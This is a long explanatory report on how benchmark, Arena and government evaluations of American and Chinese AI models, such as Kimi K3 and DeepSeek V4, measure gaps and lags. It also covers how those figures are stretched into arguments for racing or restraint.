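# How measurements of AI progress are used to argue for racing or for restraint

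## The argument from progress data to policy

Measurements of AI progress track how capable AI systems are, how different countries' systems compare, and how much a given level of capability costs. Governments, companies and campaigners often cite the same measurement to argue for opposite policies. They have cited the small gap between the best American and Chinese models as a reason to regulate less, tighten export controls on chips, invest more, or slow down.

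Most of these proposals lean towards either racing or restraint. Racing means developing AI as fast as possible to get or stay ahead of a rival. Restraint means accepting slower development or deployment for the sake of safety, alone or by agreement with others. The figures mostly concern frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given date. Many come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that testers use to score models. Others come from Arena, an evaluation company that has people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them and turns their votes into a rating.

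### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a three-year-old Beijing startup, released Kimi K3, a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). The company's release post, *Kimi K3* (2026), concedes that the model "still trails" Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the strongest models on sale from the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI. The post also gives scores on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the blogger scaling01, counts 30 on which K3 beat Anthropic's slightly older Opus 4.8, 19 on which it beat GPT-5.6 Sol and 12 on which it beat Fable 5.

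The first results from outside testers looked similar. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Axios reported in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that developers in Arena's blind comparisons preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding, which means building the visible part of a website.

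Two government bodies, the British AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a much larger gap when they tested K3 on hacking tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 averaged 17 steps of a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. On 41 tasks that asked for a working exploit of a browser flaw, K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target. The strongest models did so on an average of 20 tasks. K3 was therefore "near the frontier" in web design but not in cyberattack. Moonshot's own table included no cyber benchmarks.

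K3 also differs from its American rivals in being an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Moonshot published them on 27 July, as Lv (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Users of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol send their requests to a service and never hold the model itself. However, K3's files total 1.56 terabytes and need a great deal of hardware. Graham and Xu also point out in *Kimi's Tightrope* that the licence requires a company with more than $20 million in yearly revenue to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before it resells K3 as a cloud service.

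Within days of K3's release, people were drawing policy conclusions from it. A short Semafor item included three of them. Analysts took K3 as a sign that American chip controls have limits and that American technology companies may be overspending on AI, while a Bloomberg columnist called it a "gift" to those companies in their case against regulation. David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, had already made the case against regulation the day after the release.

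The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports an argument by Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, that export controls and the hundreds of billions going into data centres are both based on the assumption that computing power determines capability. If a company of roughly 300 people can get close to the frontier with far less hardware, both the controls and the spending need a better defence. Investors seem to have had similar doubts. The Nasdaq fell 1.4% the next day, although MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* describes the model as adding to a selloff, so K3 cannot account for the whole fall.

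### From a wide lead to calls for a slowdown

The debate predates K3. In May 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points on Arena and the best Chinese model had fewer than 1,000, according to Stanford figures that Rogelberg (2026) reports in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*. Hardly anyone could have argued then that China was about to overtake the United States.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* attributes the shock to DeepSeek's claim that training cost just $6 million, when American companies were spending tens of millions. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. The investor Marc Andreessen called the release AI's Sputnik moment.

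The *2026 AI Index Report*, published in April 2026 by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), states that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", a phrase many people have since repeated. DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025, and by March 2026 Anthropic's best model led the top Chinese model by 2.7%, or 39 Arena points.

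In the same month, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's newest model was about eight months behind the leading American systems, as Axios noted in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). This estimate sounds quite different from Stanford's finding but is compatible with it, because Stanford reported a gap and CAISI a lag. A gap is the difference in measured capability between two models, or between two countries' best models, in the units of some test. A lag is the number of months since the leader first had the capability that the follower has now. A gap of a few rating points can correspond to a lag of many months.

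In July, after the release of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3, Axios declared that America's lead in AI was gone. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that a lead of six to eight months had shrunk to "a matter of weeks" (quoted in Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). By September, newer models, most of them American, had pushed K3 from third to ninth in the Artificial Analysis ranking. The public debate had by then moved to whether the leading companies should slow down, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

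Estimates continued to vary. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3%, "the lowest on record". Stanford had reported a lower figure, 2.7%, in the spring, which suggests that the two used different measures. Seven weeks after the China Daily article, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months. Reading only one of these articles would leave a firm and rather misleading impression.

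### Measurement, bridging premise, policy

These arguments start from a measurement and end with a policy. They need at least one bridging premise, an assumption that connects the two and that the measurement does not establish. Speakers often leave these premises out, perhaps because they seem too obvious to mention. For example, to argue from a ranking of coding models that a government should or should not approve a data centre, someone needs a claim about how data centres affect the ranking and another about why the ranking matters.

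Sacks's reaction to K3 is an example of the argument for racing. *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (Axios, 2026) reports that he first cited a Chinese model's first place in Arena's front-end coding ranking and its scores at or near the frontier elsewhere. He then argued against bans on new data centres and federal approval of models before release. He needs several further claims to get from those results to those policies.

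1. Such rules would slow American developers enough to change the outcome.
2. Chinese developers would not face a similar brake. Sacks says this one aloud: "The rest of the world won't play by our rules".
3. Falling behind China would be worse than whatever harm the rules might prevent.

Evidence about regulation and Chinese policy could bear on the first two premises, but K3's scores do not. The third is partly a value judgement. Someone could accept every benchmark result in Moonshot's table, reject that premise, and support the rules.

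Amodei's essay is an example of an argument for restraint. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes its central condition, which is that democracies can slow down, but only by as much as their companies' lead over authoritarian states, since a longer slowdown would let Chinese projects pull ahead. The measurement is the size of the American lead, and the policy is a slowdown no longer than that lead. To get from one to the other, the argument assumes that developers would use the extra time to make their systems safer. It also assumes that a lead works like a stock of months, so that a country can use four of them for caution and still have the rest.

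The argument depends heavily on the second premise, which might be wrong. Chinese developers might speed up when they see an opening, or slow down too if they depend on learning from American models.

Sacks and Amodei can draw different conclusions from almost the same estimate of the United States' lead. Sacks has said that the country is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", while Amodei sees the same months as room to slow down. No test measures how large a lead would be enough. When Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington this question, nobody had a clear answer.

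### Three trends under one name

"AI progress" can refer to at least three trends, and arguments go wrong when someone measures one and draws a conclusion about another.

The speed of the frontier is the rate at which the best models improve, whoever makes them. It is often expressed using the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human would need, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. For software engineering tasks, scaling01 estimates that the time horizon doubles roughly every four months.

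The lag between countries can stay constant even while the frontier moves very fast. Suppose the leader's best model handles 16-hour tasks and the follower's handles 4-hour tasks. At one doubling every four months, the follower is two doublings, or eight months, behind. If both keep up that pace, four months later their models handle 32-hour and 8-hour tasks. The lag is still eight months, but the difference in task length has grown from 12 hours to 24. One commentator could call that a stable race and another a widening gap, and both would have the arithmetic right. For real models, the estimated lag also depends on the test. scaling01 estimated that K3 was about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index and, on preliminary data, four to five months behind on an index from the research group Epoch AI.

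Another measure of progress is the cost of a fixed capability, meaning what a buyer pays for a level of performance that some model has already reached. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* gives the average cost of a task on the Artificial Analysis index as $0.94 for K3 and $1.80 for Opus 4.8, which came out 49 days earlier and ranked below K3. On that measure, the price of roughly Opus-level work fell by almost half in seven weeks. But the price of a company's best model can rise even as the price of a given capability falls. Moonshot charges $15 per million tokens of output for K3, up from $4 for its previous model, Kimi K2.6 (tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write). These figures also show only what sellers charge, and Dean Ball of OpenAI, who found K3 "very token hungry", doubted that it was cheap to run.

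Trends in cost and capability are easy to conflate. Axios closed its release-day report by saying that America's lead was shrinking by the month as Chinese companies raced to make frontier-level intelligence cheaper and more available. This combines a claim about China's distance from the frontier with a claim about cost. Cheaper versions of older capabilities may matter enormously to customers, and to American companies' revenue, without bringing China any closer to the frontier.

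### Chinese models and open models

People also confuse the gap between countries with the gap between open and closed models, because Chinese companies tend to release open models. In mid-July 2026, the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers rent access to hundreds of systems, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Liu (2026), in *What is China's Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled*, links the Chinese preference for openness to scarcity, since companies with less hardware and investment than their American rivals gain users by giving their models away. Openness is a commercial choice that companies can reverse. Moonshot's first model was closed, and the company switched after a poor reception.

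Stanford's figures show the two gaps moving in opposite directions. Stanford HAI's chapter *Technical Performance* (2026) describes the gap between the countries as effectively closed, but reports that the best closed model's lead over the best open one grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026. An Anthropic model ranked first in both comparisons in March 2026, and it led the best Chinese model by 2.7%. The best Chinese model therefore scored higher than the best open model, so it cannot have been open itself.

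K3 was for a while both the strongest Chinese model and the strongest open one, which added to the confusion between the two categories. The distinction still matters for policy. A ban on Chinese models would not affect American open-weight models, but it would cover Chinese services that publish no weights. An American rule against publishing the weights of powerful models would bind American companies, but it would not have stopped Moonshot from publishing weights on 27 July.

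## What a gap between American and Chinese models measures

Two measurements from the spring of 2026 used different kinds of evidence. Stanford found a gap of 2.7% by comparing how people had voted on the answers of two models in the same month. CAISI gave models problems to solve and found a lag of eight months by looking for the date when an American model had first done as well as the Chinese one.

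### A percentage of an Arena score

The 2.7% gap in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) comes from two Arena ratings from March 2026. The top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7% of 1,464.

Arena's ratings are Elo-type scores, like the ratings used in chess, and only the differences between them are meaningful. On the usual scale, a lead of D points gives the higher-rated model odds of 10^(D/400) to 1, so a lead of 400 points means ten wins for every loss. A lead of 39 points gives odds of about 1.25 to 1, which means that, ignoring ties, voters comparing the two models blind would prefer the American answer about 56% of the time.

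The percentage has no such interpretation, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the scores would predict the same votes, but the 39-point gap would be 1.6% of the Chinese model's score. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points instead, the gap would be 8.4%. The percentage also depends on which score it is calculated from. Stanford gives the lead of the best closed model over the best open one as 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another. Both figures describe the same 49 points, apparently divided once by the higher score and once by the lower.

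Win rates support part of Stanford's conclusion. The American lead of more than 300 points in May 2023 meant that voters would choose the American answer about 85% of the time. By February 2025 the lead was 5 points, which meant they would choose it only slightly more than half the time. Arena voters now find the two countries' best models hard to tell apart, but it is less clear how much this reflects ability. Stanford HAI itself cites research suggesting that companies can raise their ratings by adapting models to the platform. Voters also choose the answer they like, which on a difficult question may not be the correct one.

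### The percentage in an economic model

Someone who takes these percentages literally can get a long way from the evidence. Qian and Liu (2025), in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, simulated how AI might affect economic output in China and the United States. In one version of their model, AI systems produce goods on their own, and their output is proportional to an efficiency parameter, φ (phi). Qian and Liu hold the American value at 688 and calculate the Chinese one from Δ, the American lead in AI performance:

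φ(China) = 688 / (1 + Δ)

For Δ, the paper uses the average difference between the two countries' best models on four benchmarks in Stanford's 2025 report. This gap was 21.7 percentage points at the end of 2023 and 3.4 a year later, so China's AI efficiency rises from 565 to 665, about 18%, in one year. The paper then fits a curve through the two gaps, and on that curve the gap falls below 1% after one more year. China's simulated output grows substantially as a result.

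The formula treats a difference in test scores as a ratio of productivity, but there is no reason to expect a model that answers 3.4 percentage points more questions correctly to produce 3.4% more goods. Benchmark scores also cannot exceed 100%, so two models' scores will converge near the top even if their abilities do not. The Chinese parameter also depends on which benchmark is used. If Qian and Liu had used only MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which the gap was 0.3 points, the parameter would have been 686. If they had used only MMMU, which includes images and had a gap of 8.1 points, it would have been 636.

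Qian and Liu also cite Arena percentages as evidence of convergence, though they do not use them in the formula. According to the Stanford edition they used, the American lead on Arena fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Stanford's 2026 edition, which uses a later export of Arena's ratings, gives 0.4% for February 2025, so the percentage for a past month can change between editions.

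### How CAISI estimates ability

CAISI uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together. Here the students are AI models and the questions are benchmark tasks. Each model has an ability θ (theta), each task has a difficulty δ (delta), and the probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ)

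The function σ is the logistic curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI estimates θ and δ, which can't be observed directly, by finding the values that best reproduce a table of which models solved which tasks.

In this formula the odds of success are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out of the ratio of their odds, so the stronger model's odds are higher by the same factor on every task. CAISI scales the scores so that a 400-point difference means ten times the odds, as on Arena. CAISI (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5 has roughly 14 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task.

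That advantage can look large or small depending on the task. On tasks where DeepSeek V4 succeeds 10% of the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a success rate of 61%. But GPT-5.5's lead must be less than 5 percentage points on tasks where DeepSeek V4 succeeds 95% of the time. A test full of easy tasks will therefore give two models almost the same score even when one is much more capable.

This version of the method assumes that a single number describes a model's ability in every subject, which is only roughly true. DeepSeek V4 tied with GPT-5.5 on one mathematics contest but was far behind on hacking, so no constant factor can fit both results. The factor of 14 is best read as a kind of average over the five fields CAISI tested: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics.

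### From points to months

CAISI measured the gap in time by looking for an older American model with about the same ability. On its tests, DeepSeek V4 performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, V4 was roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old, so the measured lag depended on which tests were used.

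CAISI's next estimate of the lag, in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), was shorter. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June. CAISI found its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months. In cybersecurity, the model matched Opus 4.6, released in February, so the lag was about four months.

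Some of China's apparent two-month gain between April and June may come from a change in CAISI's tests. The July assessment covers four fields and leaves out abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek V4 had done comparatively badly.

The British AI Security Institute also found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. For most of 2025, the institute had put that lag at six to ten months. The estimate compares open models with closed ones, but the open models it names are Chinese and the leading closed models are American. The official assessment of Kimi K3 by the institute and CAISI covered only cybersecurity, so it gives no overall lag.

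The longest series comes from Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index (ECI) also uses item response theory and combines results from many benchmarks. For each day since 2023, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model so far and calculates how long ago the leading American model was at that level. It counts scores within one point of each other as equal. Up to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook the then 14-month-old GPT-4.

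A lag calculated this way grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, and then it drops. The lag was about 5.3 months when Kimi K3 came out in July 2026. By 1 September, when Epoch AI took a later set of scores, no other Chinese model in the table had beaten K3, so the lag had grown to 6.8 months.

### How far behind was Kimi K3?

Companies release models only every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model's score rarely equals an American one's exactly. An analyst can compare the Chinese model's release date with those of the record-setting American models that scored just below and just above it. Using the older American model overestimates the lag, and using the newer one underestimates it. The analyst can also draw a trend line through each country's best models and measure how many months separate the lines.

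scaling01 did both for K3, on two indexes. On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 fell between Opus 4.8, which had come out 49 days earlier, and Fable 5, which had come out 37 days earlier. On Epoch's index it fell between GPT-5.3 Codex, from 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, from 5 March.

| Index | Lag from adjacent models | Lag from trend lines |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |
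| Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |

Trend lines are less affected by luck in individual releases, which is why scaling01 prefers them. But they would also be slow to reveal a real breakthrough, because one unusually good model hardly moves a line fitted through many. On both indexes, K3 was closer to the American frontier than the Chinese trend predicted. Only later Chinese models can show whether K3 was an outlier.

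The choice of index matters more than the choice of method. Tests of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, which scaling01 regards as a measure of everyday usefulness. Epoch's index accounts for how difficult each benchmark is and how well it separates strong models. A company looking for a coding assistant could reasonably care more about the Artificial Analysis index, while Epoch's is probably more useful to someone worried about the most difficult things a model can do.

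The estimated lag also has statistical error. scaling01 used a preliminary ECI score for K3 to estimate a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The score Epoch AI later published, 157.3, lies between the same two American models, so the estimate still holds. But Epoch's 90% confidence interval for K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7, and matching the ends of that interval with American models gives lags of about three to about eight months. This range does not account for uncertainty in the American scores.

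In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi put K3 at least four months behind the closed frontier, with a median guess of six months. The headline of *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, from the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, put the gap at a "couple of weeks", which is shorter than any of scaling01's four estimates.

### Lag and catch-up time

All of these lags describe the past, whereas catch-up time forecasts how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability. If the leader is G points ahead and has been gaining a points a year, the lag is roughly G/a years. If the follower will gain b points a year, the catch-up time is G/b years. The two are equal only if the follower improves as quickly as the leader did.

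K3 was about 5 points below Fable 5 on Epoch's index. The frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, so the lag was a little over four months. Chinese models would need about six months to reach Fable 5's level if they improved by 10 points a year, and about three months if they improved by 20. Benchmark scores alone can't be used to predict which pace is right, because it depends on future chips, researchers and access to stronger models.

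scaling01 made a forecast of this kind for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026 as part of a programme called Project Glasswing. Epoch had not scored it, so scaling01 estimated its ECI at 161. The Chinese trend line reaches that score in March 2027, 11 months after the model's launch and almost eight months after K3's. The 90% band around this date runs from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. Moonshot's own trend line gets there in December.

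So in July 2026 two people could have quoted the same analysis, one to say that China was five months behind and the other to say that China would take 11 months to match a model that Anthropic already had.

### Widening, steady or closing

Whether China is catching up depends on the measure and on whether the gap is counted in points or in months. In May, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* described CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap, while the Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly steady one. CAISI itself writes that the American frontier "tends to lead the PRC frontier by roughly 8 months", which also sounds steady.

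If the frontier speeds up, a gap in points can widen while the lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI found that the frontier has gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The best non-reasoning models had gained 6 points a year. An eight-month lag equals 4 points at the old pace and about 9 at the new one.

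By July the differences between the measures had grown. Using the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 if trends continued. The trend lines on Epoch's index never cross. The British institute's estimates suggest the gap is narrowing, from 6–10 months to 4–7. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes CAISI cybersecurity data in which both countries' models are improving, but Chinese models are consistently below American ones.

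Epoch's September scores make it possible to extend its series into 2026 by the same rule. The table gives the release-day lag of seven Chinese models that each set a national record.

| Chinese model | Released | Latest American record it matched | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | o1-mini, September 2024 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | July 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 3.8 |
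| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | o3, April 2025 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | o3-pro, June 2025 | 7.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | GPT-5 Pro, October 2025 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | 5.3 |

From January 2026, this table shows China catching up steadily, but from January 2025 it shows China falling further behind, recovering, and ending up slightly worse off than it began. Neither trend is very secure, because the error in each score is equivalent to a month or more. The evidence fits a lag that has fluctuated within a few months of Epoch's seven-month average better than one that has steadily shrunk or grown. The nine-month lag that Ahmed raised as a possibility in November would be high for the recent past but well below the 2024 maximum.

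### Criticism of CAISI's choices

CAISI is part of the American government, which has an interest in the result. The Decoder wrote that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". The most common technical complaint is that outsiders cannot run some of the tests. A Russian news item, takoekino.pro's *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026), objects that nobody can reproduce CAISI's results because two of its nine benchmarks are closed, and that the gap is largest on those two. A commenter in the forum thread *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* suggested that DeepSeek may have tuned V4 for public tests, or that American models may simply do best on "benchmarks that only the US government can run".

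The critics seem to be partly wrong about which tests are closed. Both count the hacking benchmark CTF-Archive-Diamond as closed, but CAISI describes it as public in its July assessment. In its DeepSeek report, CAISI identified two tests as non-public, PortBench, which is its own test of translating code between programming languages, and a set of abstract puzzles that belongs to the independent ARC Prize Foundation. So only PortBench is held by the government alone.

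CAISI also addressed some objections to its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 in advance. It says that it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and gave each of the five fields equal weight. It ran the models with the same agent software and comparable budgets. To check that it had set up DeepSeek V4 properly, it reproduced the company's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. When it tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics, it used a prompt from Z.ai, without which scores were 5–10% lower.

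These steps make it unlikely that CAISI picked tests after the fact or accidentally lowered the Chinese models' scores, but they don't show that it chose the right tests. Because CAISI weights each field equally, hacking counts for a fifth of the DeepSeek result, and people can reasonably disagree about whether it should. A Chinese agency could commit in advance to a different set of benchmarks and, in good faith, find a shorter lag.

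Epoch's index provides a check from outside the government, using a different mix of tests. It puts DeepSeek V4 Pro within a point of GPT-5, the model CAISI chose as its equal, and gives a lag of 8.5 months. CAISI's result is therefore unlikely to be an artefact of its private tests. But Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released four days before DeepSeek V4, scored almost two points higher on Epoch's index and was only 6.4 months behind. CAISI called DeepSeek V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. If Epoch's ranking is right, CAISI's eight-month estimate was fair for DeepSeek but overstated China's lag.

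CAISI and Epoch AI do not always agree so closely. In November 2025, CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking and found only a modest improvement over DeepSeek V3.1. On the index Epoch AI published soon afterwards, the two models were 6.5 points apart, which is more than five months of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

### Models that laboratories hold back

Public comparisons depend on release dates, but laboratories have models before they release them. CAISI's chart for DeepSeek V4, for example, compares only publicly released models. scaling01 notes, from Anthropic's documentation, that Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview, possibly in an earlier version, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch. In Epoch AI's published scores, no released model reached scaling01's estimate for Mythos until OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro came out on 23 April. Anthropic's staff may therefore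 have used a model of roughly that level for about two months while outsiders were comparing Chinese models with weaker ones.

A stronger hidden model makes the real gap in points larger and the catch-up time longer. It does not change the lag of a model like K3, because K3 was not close to Mythos and the lag depends only on when American models passed K3's own level. The delay between finishing a model and releasing it can distort the lag. If American companies wait six weeks and Chinese companies release immediately, every published lag is six weeks too short. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add another month to the true figure.

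In July, scaling01 went further and argued that K3 appeared to catch up largely because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their most capable models. K3 soon fell in the Artificial Analysis ranking as new American models came out. That fits the argument, but K3 would also have fallen if the companies had only just finished those models. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, and no public index would include them.

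## How saturated tests and distillation distort the measured gap

Published scores can mislead even when neither country is holding a model back. Some tests have become so easy that strong models get similar scores. Others have public questions that developers can train on. Developers also decide which of their own results to publish. A Chinese model may have learned the tested skills from an American one, and its score can then accurately reflect the model's ability but be weak evidence of what its developer could do alone.

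### Scores near the ceiling

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it hardly separates them. Near the top of the scale, a large advantage amounts to only a few percentage points. On the science test GPQA-Diamond, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. Within that six-point gap, DeepSeek V4 Pro made two and a half times as many mistakes. It gave 9 right answers for every wrong one, while GPT-5.5 gave 24, so GPT-5.5's odds of success were about 2.7 times as high. On a test of middling difficulty, the same advantage in odds would have produced scores of about 38% and 62%.

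The table makes both comparisons for all nine of CAISI's benchmarks. The odds ratio is GPT-5.5's odds of success divided by DeepSeek V4's.

| Benchmark | Field | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% | 0 | 1.0 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 99% | 3 | 4.1 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 100% | 3 | no finite value |
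| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 79% | 5 | 1.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 90% | 96% | 6 | 2.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 74% | 81% | 7 | 1.5 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 79% | 33 | 4.4 |
| PortBench | Software | 44% | 78% | 34 | 4.5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 32% | 71% | 39 | 5.2 |

The gap in points is more than five times as large on ARC-AGI-2 as on GPQA-Diamond, but the odds ratio is only about 1.7 times as large, so much of the apparent disagreement between the two tests comes from measuring the gap in points. On FrontierScience and SWE-Bench Verified, the odds ratios are low even though neither model scores close to 100%. Either the models really are closer on that work, or these tests are poor at telling strong models apart.

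The mathematics contests barely separate the models. Converting their scores to odds corrects for the squeezing at the top of the scale, but a test on which both models make only a handful of mistakes still contains very little information. SMT 2025 has 58 problems, so the 3-point gap behind the ratio of 4.1 amounts to fewer than two problems. The ratio is rough even on GPQA-Diamond. It falls from 2.7 to 2.3 when calculated from the scores in CAISI's July report, which are given to one decimal place as 90.4% and 95.5%. Allowing for the standard errors in that report, it could be anywhere from about 1 to about 5.

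On saturated tests, chance can determine which model ranks higher. In the July report, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on SMT 2025 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 95.0%, a difference within the margin of error. But on PortBench, Mythos Preview led by 80.1% to 41.7%.

Saturation can also make a follower appear to catch up, because the leader reaches the top of the scale first and the follower's score then closes in even if the gap in underlying ability does not shrink. scaling01 checked whether this explained why Chinese companies had gained faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025. Moonshot and Z.ai still had the highest peak rates of improvement after a transformation that stretches out the top of the scale, so the ceiling does not seem to be the main reason for China's gains on that index. Other possible explanations scaling01 lists include distillation,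 training aimed at the skills the index tests, and the fact that following is easier than leading.

### Public questions and self-reported scores

Contamination happens when a test's questions or answers get into a model's training data. It raises the model's score more than its ability. Developers can also train a model on tasks that closely resemble a public test. Held-out benchmarks, whose tasks are not public, make both much harder.

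Contamination might explain why DeepSeek V4 looked two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose and eight months behind on those CAISI chose. The model did badly on both of CAISI's held-out tests, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The contrast with public tests is sharpest in software engineering, where DeepSeek V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public SWE-Bench Verified and by 34 points on PortBench.

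Training on the public test may have raised every company's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, but CAISI's results are weak evidence that it helped DeepSeek more than others. DeepSeek V4 scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified and 44% on PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, scored almost the same, with 73% and 41%. PortBench also separates American models from one another more sharply: Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was 2 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified and 18 points behind on PortBench. DeepSeek V4's drop therefore needs no special explanation. The largest gap of all was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is also public.

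The choice of tests probably explains more of the difference between two months and eight. This doesn't require bad faith, since DeepSeek, for example, could not have reported a score on CAISI's private PortBench. But a developer naturally publishes the results that show its model at its best. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI then measured it as significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported for Kimi K3, 24 tested vision or work as an agent. scaling01 found that none of the 35 tested very long documents or serious mathematics.

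Testing conditions also affect the measured gap. CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, agent software and the amount of text it lets a model generate. If a chart compares a company's own score for its model with an outside evaluator's score for a rival, part of the gap may therefore come from the testing conditions.

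Arena has no fixed list of questions to leak, though companies may be able to raise their ratings by adapting models to its voters' tastes. American companies can do this too, so it would narrow the measured gap between the countries only if Chinese companies did more of it. K3 came first in Arena's web design comparisons but scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on FrontierMath's very difficult mathematics problems. Adaptation to Arena could explain these results, but so could real skill at web design.

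A tester might score the wrong model. In September 2026, according to The Korea Times, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of passing some of their users' requests to Claude, Anthropic's family of models. If a company did this during a test, the measured gap would shrink because the tester would be partly comparing Claude with itself. CAISI ran the published weights of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which avoided this problem.

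### How distillation works

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the simplest version, a developer sends the stronger model many thousands of prompts and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The stronger model can also grade the weaker model's attempts or write tasks for it to practise on. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes these methods and notes that laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's model without permission.

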